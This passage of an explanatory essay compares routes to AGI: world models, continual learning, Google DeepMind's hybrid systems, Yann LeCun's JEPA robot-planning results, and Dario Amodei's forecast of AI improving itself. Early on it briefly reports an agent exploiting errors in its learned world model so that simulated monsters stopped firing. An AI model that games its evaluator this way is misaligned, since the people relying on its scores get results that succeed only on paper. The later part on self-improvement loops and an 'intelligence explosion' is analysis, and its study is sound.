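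The method still works beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the method helped a neural network find workable settings for an electricity grid in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and reduced one kind of error in reading DNA by 30%. These are practical problems, but in each a program can calculate whether an answer is good.

An accurate world model could supply scores where nobody can write an evaluator. A robot could simulate 100 ways to move a glass and choose one in which the glass doesn't break. But a learned model is an imperfect evaluator, and a search exploits its errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber discovered when their agent stopped the simulated monsters from firing. The more possibilities a planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that succeeds only because the model is wrong.

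Hassabis knew about this problem. On the podcast he said DeepMind was testing whether its world models obeyed Newton's laws. He said it was using game engines, which calculate physics from explicit equations, to build simple tests such as balls rolling down tracks. The models, he said, were still approximations and not accurate enough to rely on for robotics. Tests like these reliably measure the accuracy of the world model itself, at least for physics that programmers already know how to write down.

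### Continual learning

Hassabis wanted to combine foundation models with the methods of AlphaZero and related systems, which kept building on what they had already learned. He told Kantrowitz that this kind of continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

One obstacle is that training a network on new material can damage what it learned before. Suppose a robot models sliding with a single number, the distance a glass moves after a standard push. It learns 4 cm on dry tables. A week of training on wet tables then moves the number to 8 cm, which is wrong for dry ones. A large network has billions of parameters and could store both distances, but it can still forget because many facts share the same parameters.

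Mixing old examples with new ones helps. MuZero keeps its most recent million board games and trains on samples from them. This is harder for an assistant with millions of users, because its developer would have to store a representative sample of everything the model has learned and keep training on it.

Another obstacle is the lack of a reliable score for an assistant's answers. AlphaZero could safely learn from every game because the result was never in doubt, but a user who corrects an assistant may be wrong. The assistant would pick up users' errors if it learned from every correction, though it wouldn't learn much by ignoring them. Developers would also find it hard to vouch for the safety of a model that has changed since they tested it.

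In November 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google Research presented Nested Learning, a way to reduce forgetting by treating a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some parts change with every new stretch of text and others only rarely, so the fast parts can store a new fact without immediately disturbing the slow ones. Their test model, Hope, did better than standard designs on language tasks and on finding details in long texts. But Hope was small, and reducing forgetting doesn't determine which corrections a model should accept.

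Hassabis continued to describe the problem as open. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that current systems lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistency (Gaurav, 2026, *Why today's AI falls short of true general intelligence*). In an April interview summarised by Stellar Moments, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the problems still to solve. Neither list included world models, nor did the list of breakthroughs he gave Kantrowitz. He may have considered world models well under way, or thought of them as part of long-term planning.

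### How far Gemini had converged

On the podcast, Hassabis said DeepMind would eventually have to combine Gemini, its image generator, Genie and the game-playing agent SIMA into "one big model". He thought this might be a candidate for "proto-AGI".

Google took a step in that direction in May 2026, but *I/O 2026* (Google, 2026) announced two separate models, Gemini Omni for creating things and Gemini 3.5 for reasoning and acting. At launch, Omni could generate only video (9to5Google, 2026), though Google said that images and audio would follow. In August, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) presented an update to developers as a set of creative controls for video.

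Genie also remained separate. When Hadsell and colleagues announced Genie 4 in October, DeepMind's website still listed it among its specialised models, along with Veo and the Gemini models for robots. Gemini supplied reasoning to Genie, but as a separate model directing it. By late 2026, Gemini had absorbed much of video generation, but actions were still simulated outside it, so DeepMind's systems looked more like hybrids than like the single model Hassabis had planned.

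Because the models are separate, Genie has to show what will happen next in a world as an image, which Gemini then has to interpret. A merged model could use its predictions internally, as MuZero does, and generate an image only when a person wanted to see one. It could also base those predictions partly on what it had learned from text about chemistry or careers, which Hassabis's longer plans would require. But engineers can test and replace separate models one at a time, without the loss of other skills seen in SIMA 2.

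### Why the route suits Google

Hassabis's route calls for language models, video, simulation, robotics, search and perhaps a new method of learning. Google is one of the few companies that work on all of these. On the podcast, he said that DeepMind put about half of its effort into scaling and half into innovation. If AGI needed more scientific innovations, he said, "I would back us to be the place to do it."

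Hassabis contrasted this breadth with Anthropic, telling Kantrowitz that its people "just do coding and language models". Google has spent a great deal of money on things that AGI doesn't need if language and code are enough, but otherwise Anthropic will have to catch up in several fields at once. Hassabis had worked on games and simulations for decades before this rivalry existed, so he probably didn't adopt the theory to suit Google, though Google does benefit when customers and investors believe it.

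Google also sells some parts of this hybrid. Nawalgaria, a Google product manager, wrote that AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026. DeepMind's May 2026 report on AlphaEvolve's successes included the payments company Klarna and FM Logistic, a logistics company. The report's figures come from Google, which sells the product, and its customers.

Google's breadth did not guarantee that it would stay ahead. Anthropic had a narrower focus but built one of the best players of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was well behind schedule. Google was also losing senior researchers. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's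 chief scientist, was leaving to found a company that would automate research.

Hassabis also became chief scientist of Alphabet and moved to AGI strategy and scientific applications. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of developing Gemini, including merging the models.

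## Why does Yann LeCun reject language models when Hassabis keeps them?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He was raising money to build AI without language models while Google was building its systems around Gemini. LeCun agrees with Hassabis that human-level intelligence needs a world model, but he doesn't think a language model belongs in the same system. They also disagree about whether a world model should generate pictures, though someone could agree with Hassabis on one question and LeCun on the other.

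### "Language is easy"

LeCun told an audience at Davos that language models had succeeded "because language is easy", as Kahn reported. Text comes in tokens that carry meaning, and a network can assign a probability to each one. A camera produces a continuous, noisy signal, and nobody can list all the possible next frames. LeCun pointed out that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody had a domestic robot or a car that could drive itself anywhere.

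LeCun also argued that people can plan because they can predict what their actions will do, and he could not imagine a working agent without that ability. In another Davos interview, which Stellar Moments summarised, he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". He thinks people overrate these models because they are fluent. In April he said they "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

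Hassabis agrees that agents need to predict consequences, but he rejects the claim that language models can't learn to do this. Since January, the evidence has increasingly supported him, at least for software and for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. LeCun's point about robots has held up better, but we can't tell from the lack of domestic robots whether what's missing is a world model, better hands or cheaper motors.

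LeCun also argues that video provides far more data than text. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), an unofficial summary of his talk at AI House Davos, reports that his team trained its latest model on about 100 years of video. That is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bytes, about 100 times as much as the text used to train the biggest language models. The comparison overstates video's advantage, because most of those bytes record wallpaper, leaves and other details that LeCun wants a model to ignore. The argument also applies only to models trained only on text. Hassabis's model, Gemini, trains on video too, so the need for real-world data is not an objection to it.

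LeCun's favourite example is a ten-year-old who clears a dinner table and fills the dishwasher without having done it before. He thinks the child succeeds because of a world model. He is probably right, although the child has also handled plates for years, watched adults do the job, and understood the request.

### Predicting an encoding

LeCun's alternative starts from a criticism of video generators. Suppose a camera pans halfway across a room and stops, and a model has to continue the video without footage of the people in the other half. LeCun argues that a network trained to predict pixels will either blur those people or, if it is a diffusion model, generate attractive faces but get the underlying motion wrong. He says he tried generative methods on natural video for 15 years without success.

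LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses an encoder to turn video into lists of numbers. A second network predicts the numbers for the part of the video it hasn't seen, rather than the pixels themselves. This lets the encoder leave out details that are impossible to predict.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe Meta's best-known version, which LeCun co-wrote. The training program takes a video, y, and hides patches of it to make an incomplete copy, x. It then reduces

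loss = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches. Ē is a second copy of the encoder that sees the whole video. The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, over the hidden patches only. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.7) for a patch and Ē gives (0.5, 0.6), the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The network can reduce its loss to zero without learning anything if the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every video, because its output for future frames is then perfectly predictable. Researchers call this collapse. A video generator avoids it because it must match the pixels the camera recorded, which training can't change.

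Meta's safeguard is to keep Ē out of the predictor's reach. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the loss but treats Ē's output as fixed, so it can't pull the target towards the prediction. After each step, Ē's parameters move slightly towards E's:

new Ē = m × old Ē + (1 − m) × E, with m just below 1

A constant answer would still have a loss of zero. The safeguard only makes training unlikely to end up there.

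LeCun's evidence that the encodings capture some physics is a test in which his team showed the model videos of a ball stopping in mid-air, changing shape or vanishing. The model's prediction error jumped. He compared this to infants, who stare at a floating object at ten months but don't notice anything odd at six months. The test doesn't show that the model can choose actions, which requires much more than detecting impossible events.

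### Planning with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video, without any action data. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded positions. The recordings included failures and had no task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next frame's encoding from the current frame's encoding and a movement of the arm.

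To give the robot a goal, the researchers show it a picture of the finished task. The program tries out hundreds of random movements in the model and prefers those that minimise

‖predicted encoding − encoding of the goal picture‖₁

It samples more movements around the best ones, repeats this ten times, makes one movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. In one of them they compared it with two rivals. Octo imitates recorded actions, and Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia that the researchers had trained further to respond to the arm's movements. Each system had ten attempts at each task:

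| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, calls that a 15-fold advantage, which understates the gap because V-JEPA 2-AC also tried ten times as many candidate movements. Cosmos tried 80 in each of ten rounds, at 0.3 seconds per candidate. V-JEPA 2-AC tried 800 in each round, at 0.002 seconds per candidate, which is 150 times as fast.

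This is the most direct comparison of LeCun's approach with a video generator, and it favours LeCun. But his own colleagues ran it, and they believed it was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. Cosmos may also have done worse partly because it had time for only a tenth as many tries. Nobody has published the same test for Veo or Genie.

The robot also had a lot of help with its planning, which looked only one movement ahead, at most about 13 cm. For tasks where it had to place an object, it received three pictures in order, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. People had worked out these stages, much as they had for Dreamer 4's diamonds. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

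### What each method gives up

Speed is the best practical argument for JEPA. A robot that has to compare many movements can't take 0.3 seconds to predict the result of each one, and predicting visual details like the tablecloth won't help it choose.

The best argument against JEPA is that unpredictable details may still matter. V-JEPA 2-AC gives one prediction for each action, and training on absolute differences draws that prediction towards the median. For the glass pushed twice towards the edge, the median is the short slide, so a planner would not account for the 19% risk of a fall. A video generator can at least produce the long slide in some of its videos. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a version of JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes, but researchers have tested it only on toy problems.

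Pictures are also useful to people. DeepMind's researchers could watch a simulated robot reach for a banana instead of a brush, whereas an engineer can't interpret a list of 1,408 numbers for each patch of an image. LeCun's example of the panned camera is also weaker than he suggests. If the robot's task is to clear the table, a generator can fill in any plausible faces without guessing the real ones, though drawing them does waste effort.

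The two methods can also work together, as they did to set the Physics-IQ record.

### Larger models and longer tasks

In October 2026, Meta released a much larger robot model. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that prediction error fell with C, the amount of computation used in training, according to

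error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that no amount of computation would remove and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They fitted four formulas to models of up to 2 billion parameters and chose this one because it best matched the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Abilities also arrived in a sensible order. Models learned to move the arm at around 10²⁰ calculations, to get round an obstacle at around 10²¹, and to push an object towards a target only at around 10²².

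This time the robot received a single picture of the final state. Zholus and colleagues also ran two vision-language-action models, which are foundation models that take in pictures and a written instruction and output a robot's movements:

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
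| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The researchers warn against treating this as a contest, because the goals and the training differed. They suspect that the text-driven models failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their robot data. Even so, the models descended from language models did best on the longest task, which one would not expect from LeCun's argument. RoboJEPA's 27% is also well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 50% and 80%. The tests weren't identical, but the pictures of intermediate stages probably accounted for much of V-JEPA 2-AC's success.

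*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far ahead such planning works. On simulated tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps, models that predicted five steps ahead could reliably identify good actions only when the goal was five to ten steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend that range.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, whose predictions are perfect. As they moved the target from five steps away to twenty, success still fell from 92% to 41%. The planner was choosing the action that ended closest to the goal, and good plans often begin by moving away from it. A robot may have to back off and go round a jug before it can reach a glass. No improvement in the world model fixes this. The planner has to imagine all the way to the goal, use a better measure of progress, or have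 nearer goals to aim for:

| Method, for a distant goal | Success |
|---|---|
| Imagine five steps at a time, without looking again | 23% |
| Imagine five steps, act, look again | 30% |
| Imagine as far as the goal | 47% |
| Aim for nearby subgoals taken from an expert | 76% |

LeCun acknowledges this gap. At Davos he gave the example of a trip from New York to Paris, which nobody plans one muscle movement at a time. The traveller decides to catch a plane, which means getting to the airport, which means finding a taxi. LeCun called planning at several levels like this "a completely unsolved problem in AI". Hassabis described the same gap with the example of the student's degree.

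He also said that language can describe some of the high-level actions but not the low-level ones. A language model could therefore plan those high-level actions, since it can already write down the steps of a trip to Paris. DeepMind uses Gemini in this way to direct SIMA 2.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Alrasheed and colleagues let a world model choose among eight actions proposed by π0, another vision-language-action model, and success rose from 65% to 77%. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that giving a vision-language-action model V-JEPA 2's encodings raised its success rate by 7.4% on one set of tasks. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos, and suggested that a similar link would let people give a robot its goals in words. The research built on LeCun's method looks much closer to Hassabis's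 hybrid than LeCun's speeches do.

### AMI Labs and the pitch to investors

AMI Labs stated its core belief on its website in January: "Real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world", as Quartz reported. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that the Paris company had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The company was less than three months old, and its investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

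AMI Labs has disclosed little since then, and *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch report, uses it as the leading example. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA both come from Meta, so the best public evidence for LeCun's method comes from the company he left. LeCun has kept publishing. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, reports an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model with good training data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. That is evidence against relying on size alone, but Hassabis doesn't do that either.

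Gary Marcus wants a third kind of system. In January he repeated the "dead end" headline with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest to say that ChatGPT is a dead-end*, and referred readers to his 2020 essay arguing for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Such a system might record that a glass is half full and stands 10 cm from the edge of a table, and apply a rule that unsupported objects fall. An engineer can read these entries and correct one without disturbing the rest, which isn't possible with Genie's parameters or JEPA's encodings. The system also can't treat the same position differently depending on how it arrived there, as the taxi networks did. But it needs a way to turn a camera's view into those entries, and people would struggle to write a rule for how far a wet glass slides. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for its games suggests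 that a neural network can learn to write such models, at least for a grid of coloured squares.

A commenter on Marcus's post argues that world models "as touted" are "just the next pitch to VCs" (venture capitalists), with no real conceptual progress behind them. The commenter's reasons are that nobody knows how to model having a body, and that symbolic AI already tried to model the world and failed.

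The suspicion about money is reasonable. AMI Labs raised a billion dollars before it had a product, and LeCun has since joined an AI investment fund alongside Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). "World model" is also vague enough that founders can apply it to almost any product. But the claim that there has been no progress is wrong. Anyone can download RoboJEPA and test it on a robot. Its larger versions predict more accurately and generally perform better with a real arm.

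### The argument about "general"

A month before Davos, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough of the possible lines in memory. The name of his company, AMI, comes from the same view. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer and said that Meta preferred "AMI".

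Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. For example, a learner that expects unsupported glasses to fall will do well in this world but badly in one where they rise. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and foundation models both came close to this. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

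LeCun and Hassabis mostly meant different things by "general intelligence". LeCun meant performing well at every kind of problem, which people don't do, while Hassabis meant being able to learn any kind, which people roughly can. Both can be right about people, since someone can learn chess at 40 and still play it poorly.

Hassabis's definition is too broad to settle much, though. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody calls it intelligent. If foundation models are already general in this sense, they must lack something else. At Davos he used a different and more useful standard, which was having all the cognitive capabilities humans have. LeCun doesn't object to that target, since he talks about "human-level intelligence" himself.

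### Can a useful technology be a dead end?

In January, Hassabis replied to LeCun that foundation models had already proved too useful to be a dead end. LeCun doesn't deny that they are useful. When Gamble asked him about this in *AI for the Real World*, he said that there was a market for them but that they would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. A useful technology can still be a dead end. Airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic about a decade before aeroplanes did, but modern airliners were not developed from them.

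Calling language models a "dead end" can mean that they won't reach AGI on their own. Their usefulness doesn't refute that, and Hassabis himself put the chance that transformers would be enough at 50/50. The phrase can also mean that the eventual AGI won't use them, and Hassabis's reply has some force against that claim. A system with all human cognitive capabilities must be able to talk, read and write code, which foundation models already do well. Researchers also keep building them into the systems meant to surpass them, including robots that plan with LeCun's own encodings.

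That makes it likely that something like Gemini will be part of the first AGI, but it doesn't justify Hassabis's certainty ("Of that, I'm sure"). A system that learned from video first might learn language later, as children do, without needing a descendant of today's language models. Nobody has built such a system, and AMI Labs hasn't said it is close.

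## Could language models reach AGI by improving themselves?

Language models could lead to AGI without being part of it, if they were good enough at research to build it. At Davos, Dario Amodei forecast something close to this, with models that can program and do AI research building better models, which build better ones again, until one can do everything people can. Continual learning and the other problems on Hassabis's list would still need solving, but language models might solve them instead of people.

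### Amodei's forecast

In Paris a year earlier, Amodei had told Zanny Minton Beddoes that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. When she asked in Davos whether he stood by that, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off". His reasoning, in the World Economic Forum's transcript, comes down to four steps:

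1. Language models become good at programming and at AI research.
2. Developers use them to make the next generation of models, which are better at both.
3. The cycle repeats and speeds up.
4. Within one or two years, or a little longer, it produces a model that is better than people at everything.

Amodei's evidence for the first step was that some of Anthropic's engineers had told him they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish. He was less sure about the third step, because AI can't speed up some parts of the cycle, such as making chips or training the model. He could imagine a delay of a few years, but found it "very hard" to see how it could take longer.

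The last step has the least support. Practice at AI research makes a model better at AI research, but Amodei didn't explain on the panel why it would also make the model better at chemistry. He may have thought it too obvious to mention, since new language models have usually improved at many things at once. However, training a model in one area doesn't always improve it in others. For example, SIMA 2 got worse at science when DeepMind trained it to play games.

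### How fast the loop could turn

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to make a new model, with eight months spent on thinking and programming and four on training the model and waiting for chips. Suppose also that each model halves the thinking and programming needed for the next one.

| Generation | Thinking and programming | Training and chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
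| 2 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 1 month | 4 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 0.5 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |

The five generations take 35.5 months instead of 60. This large acceleration levels off because the laboratory can never produce a model more often than every four months. Without the fixed four months, the same five generations would take 15.5 months, and any number of further generations would fit into the next two weeks. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" imagine something like this second case. Amodei's remark about chips and training time is closer to the first, although better models might also make training faster.

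The halving is also an assumption. If the easy improvements run out and each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel and every model takes 12 months. Amodei and Hassabis could agree about everything models could do in January 2026 and still disagree about whether the halving would happen.

### What a program can check

Hassabis accepted much of Amodei's argument. He agreed that models were already helping with programming and some research, and he could see a self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics. He doubted how far the loop would extend beyond those fields, and his first concern was checking the results.

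A model learns fastest when something can tell it quickly and reliably whether it was right. A proof checker such as Lean does this for mathematics by verifying that each line of a proof follows from the previous ones. Nothing comparable exists for a new chemical compound, which somebody has to make and test. The difference is enormous when a system has many ideas and most of them are bad. Here is how long it might take to check 1,000 ideas, with invented but plausible numbers:

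| Kind of idea | Time for each check | Checks at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or short program | 1 second | 1 | 17 minutes |
| Small experiment in AI training | 6 hours | 100 | 2.5 days |
| Laboratory experiment | 1 week | 10 | nearly 2 years |

The middle row matters most for Amodei's forecast. His loop needs AI research to be easy to check, but doesn't need chemistry to be, at least at first. Much of AI research is easy to check, because a training run ends with a number that shows whether the change helped. A system could even work on world models this way, since anyone with enough recorded video can measure how well a network predicts it.

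This approach is limited because an improvement that works in a small network may not work in a large one, and a full-sized test can take months. There is also no obvious way to score some of what Hassabis thinks is missing. He wants a system that is consistent across all cognitive tasks, but researchers can only test the tasks they have thought of.

On the panel, Hassabis said that if the loop did work in engineering and mathematics, there would still be a theoretical question about how much of natural science those two fields could solve. He also thought one or two ingredients might be missing for coming up with new questions or hypotheses. He called this the highest level of scientific creativity and "much much harder" than solving an existing problem.

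### Three famous problems

Mathematics has since put the first half of that claim to the test, as AI solved several famous problems during 2026.

One is about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the maximum is five of the six pairs, which you can get by placing the points at the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how this maximum grows for large numbers of points and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled square grid. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

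Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can break down. Its official description listed four precise statements, and proving any one of them would win the prize. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is roughly 100 years of continuous work for one agent.

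The question had been public for 26 years, but Live Science also reports a dispute over credit for OpenAI's method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that flows can break down even with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

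The third result is about how long a computer needs to solve 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, their running time must still grow at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. In October OpenAI's AI refuted this, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the proof came with a version checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm with no human input.

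A year earlier, Georgiev and colleagues had thought AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea. It would be hard to say the same about these systems. The proofs about fluids and 3-SAT also came in a form that a computer could check, and Hassabis expected a self-improvement loop to work on problems whose answers can be checked that way.

But people had posed all three problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November, dates from 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The count is good evidence that AI can solve hard problems, but it doesn't show whether AI can pose them, because a problem only gets on the list once mathematicians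 have been discussing it.

Hassabis's distinction is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Nobody proves something this difficult in a single step. A system has to guess at intermediate results that might help, and each guess is a small new question, though the system doesn't have to decide that fluid flow is worth studying.

Small questions may be enough for Amodei's loop. The transformer came out of an attempt in 2017 to make machine translation better and faster to train, and its inventors had a standard test and a score to beat. If the missing breakthroughs are like that one, a system that is very good at solving the problems it is given could find them. But if somebody first has to notice that the field has been asking the wrong question, the system might just keep working on that question.

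### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether a system can do more than answer the questions people give it. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes the version in which developers train an AI only on what people knew before 1901. They then see whether it can arrive, without hints, at what Einstein published in 1905. That year he explained the photoelectric effect and the jiggling of small particles in water, set out special relativity, and derived E = mc². (Hassabis has also given the version with a 1910 cut-off and general relativity.)

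The idea is attractive because the model would have to find answers that are already in the training text of today's models. It would be awkward to build, though, because old physics books often survive in later editions, and one modern footnote could reveal an answer. There is also far less text to train on, so a model trained on Victorian libraries might fail from lack of data, and that failure would not be evidence about its creativity.

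Somebody also has to decide what to ask the system. A researcher who tells it to reconcile the laws of electricity with the apparently constant speed of light has already done some of Einstein's work. One who simply asks for new physics may get 10,000 theories. The researcher can pick out special relativity because they learned it at university, but nobody in 1905 could have picked it out that way. A fair test would have to make the system choose among the theories itself.

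It isn't clear what should count as passing. By 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that special relativity uses to compare the measurements of moving observers. But Lorentz still believed in the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, and Einstein did without it. A system that produced Lorentz's equations but kept the ether would have the right mathematics without the idea that made Einstein famous.

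A more basic problem with using this as a test of AGI is that almost every physicist alive in 1901 failed it, so a system could fail too and still be as intelligent as any of them. A system could also pass without being able to clear a table, an ability that Hassabis's definition of AGI requires. The test makes more sense as a measure of scientific invention alone. It would work better with dozens of discoveries and cut-off dates, because a single success might be luck and a single failure would show little, since even Lorentz failed.

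It is also unclear whether passing the test would require a world model. Einstein imagined chasing a beam of light, which fits Hassabis's view that scientists run simulations in their heads. But the facts he needed were already in print, and he did no experiments of his own, so this is one great discovery that a system working only with text and equations might conceivably have made.

### Proteins and patients

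Hassabis's point about experiments is easier to test, and his own best-known work partly contradicts it. Biologists used to spend years finding the shape of a single protein. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that AlphaFold does this in seconds and that DeepMind used it to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Researchers could use the predictions without checking each one in a laboratory, partly because AlphaFold also estimates how accurate each part of a predicted structure is.

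AlphaFold could do this because it was trained on about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over 50 years. AI can replace many experiments in fields that have such a collection, but in other fields people still have to do them.

AlphaFold is a specialised system, so its success is weak evidence of what language models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) is more relevant. It describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. For each of five targets, some designs appeared to bind in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

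A biologist can test many designs at the same time. If each has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). The experiment is still necessary, as Hassabis said it would be, but it isn't much of an obstacle when one round of testing is usually enough.

Medicines are different because a trial that has to follow patients for a year cannot finish sooner, however capable the system that designed the drug. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis runs for Alphabet, began in 2021. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, it planned to apply by the end of 2026 for permission to begin its first human trial.

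Slow experiments limit how quickly AI can change medicine, which isn't the same as how quickly it can become AGI. A Nobel laureate in chemistry also has to wait for lab results, but that doesn't make the laureate less intelligent. The wait would delay AGI only if a system needed those results to learn to think like a chemist. The protein designs suggest that it can learn quite a lot of this from what chemists have already written.

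Robotics is a better example for Hassabis. What he means by general intelligence includes human physical skills, such as handling a wet glass, that hardly anyone has described in writing. A self-improving system would have to practice these skills, either with real hardware or in a simulator accurate enough to replace it, which would be a world model.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In May, Hassabis told the news site Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", but that the systems weren't yet getting better on their own. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) also quotes him as saying that all the leading laboratories were focused on this stronger kind of self-improvement, and that it carried risks.

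By December, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Amodei's forecast for software engineering runs until January 2027, so it's a little early to judge it. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, which also includes deciding what to build and recognizing when that decision was wrong. If programming took up 40% of a researcher's week and AI reduced that time to zero, the researcher would get about 1.7 times as much work done. That would be soft self-improvement, but the loop in Amodei's forecast would require automating the other 60% as well.

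People who follow AI closely disagree about how soon it will be able to improve itself. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel had earlier thought that superintelligence was most of a decade away, and a major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

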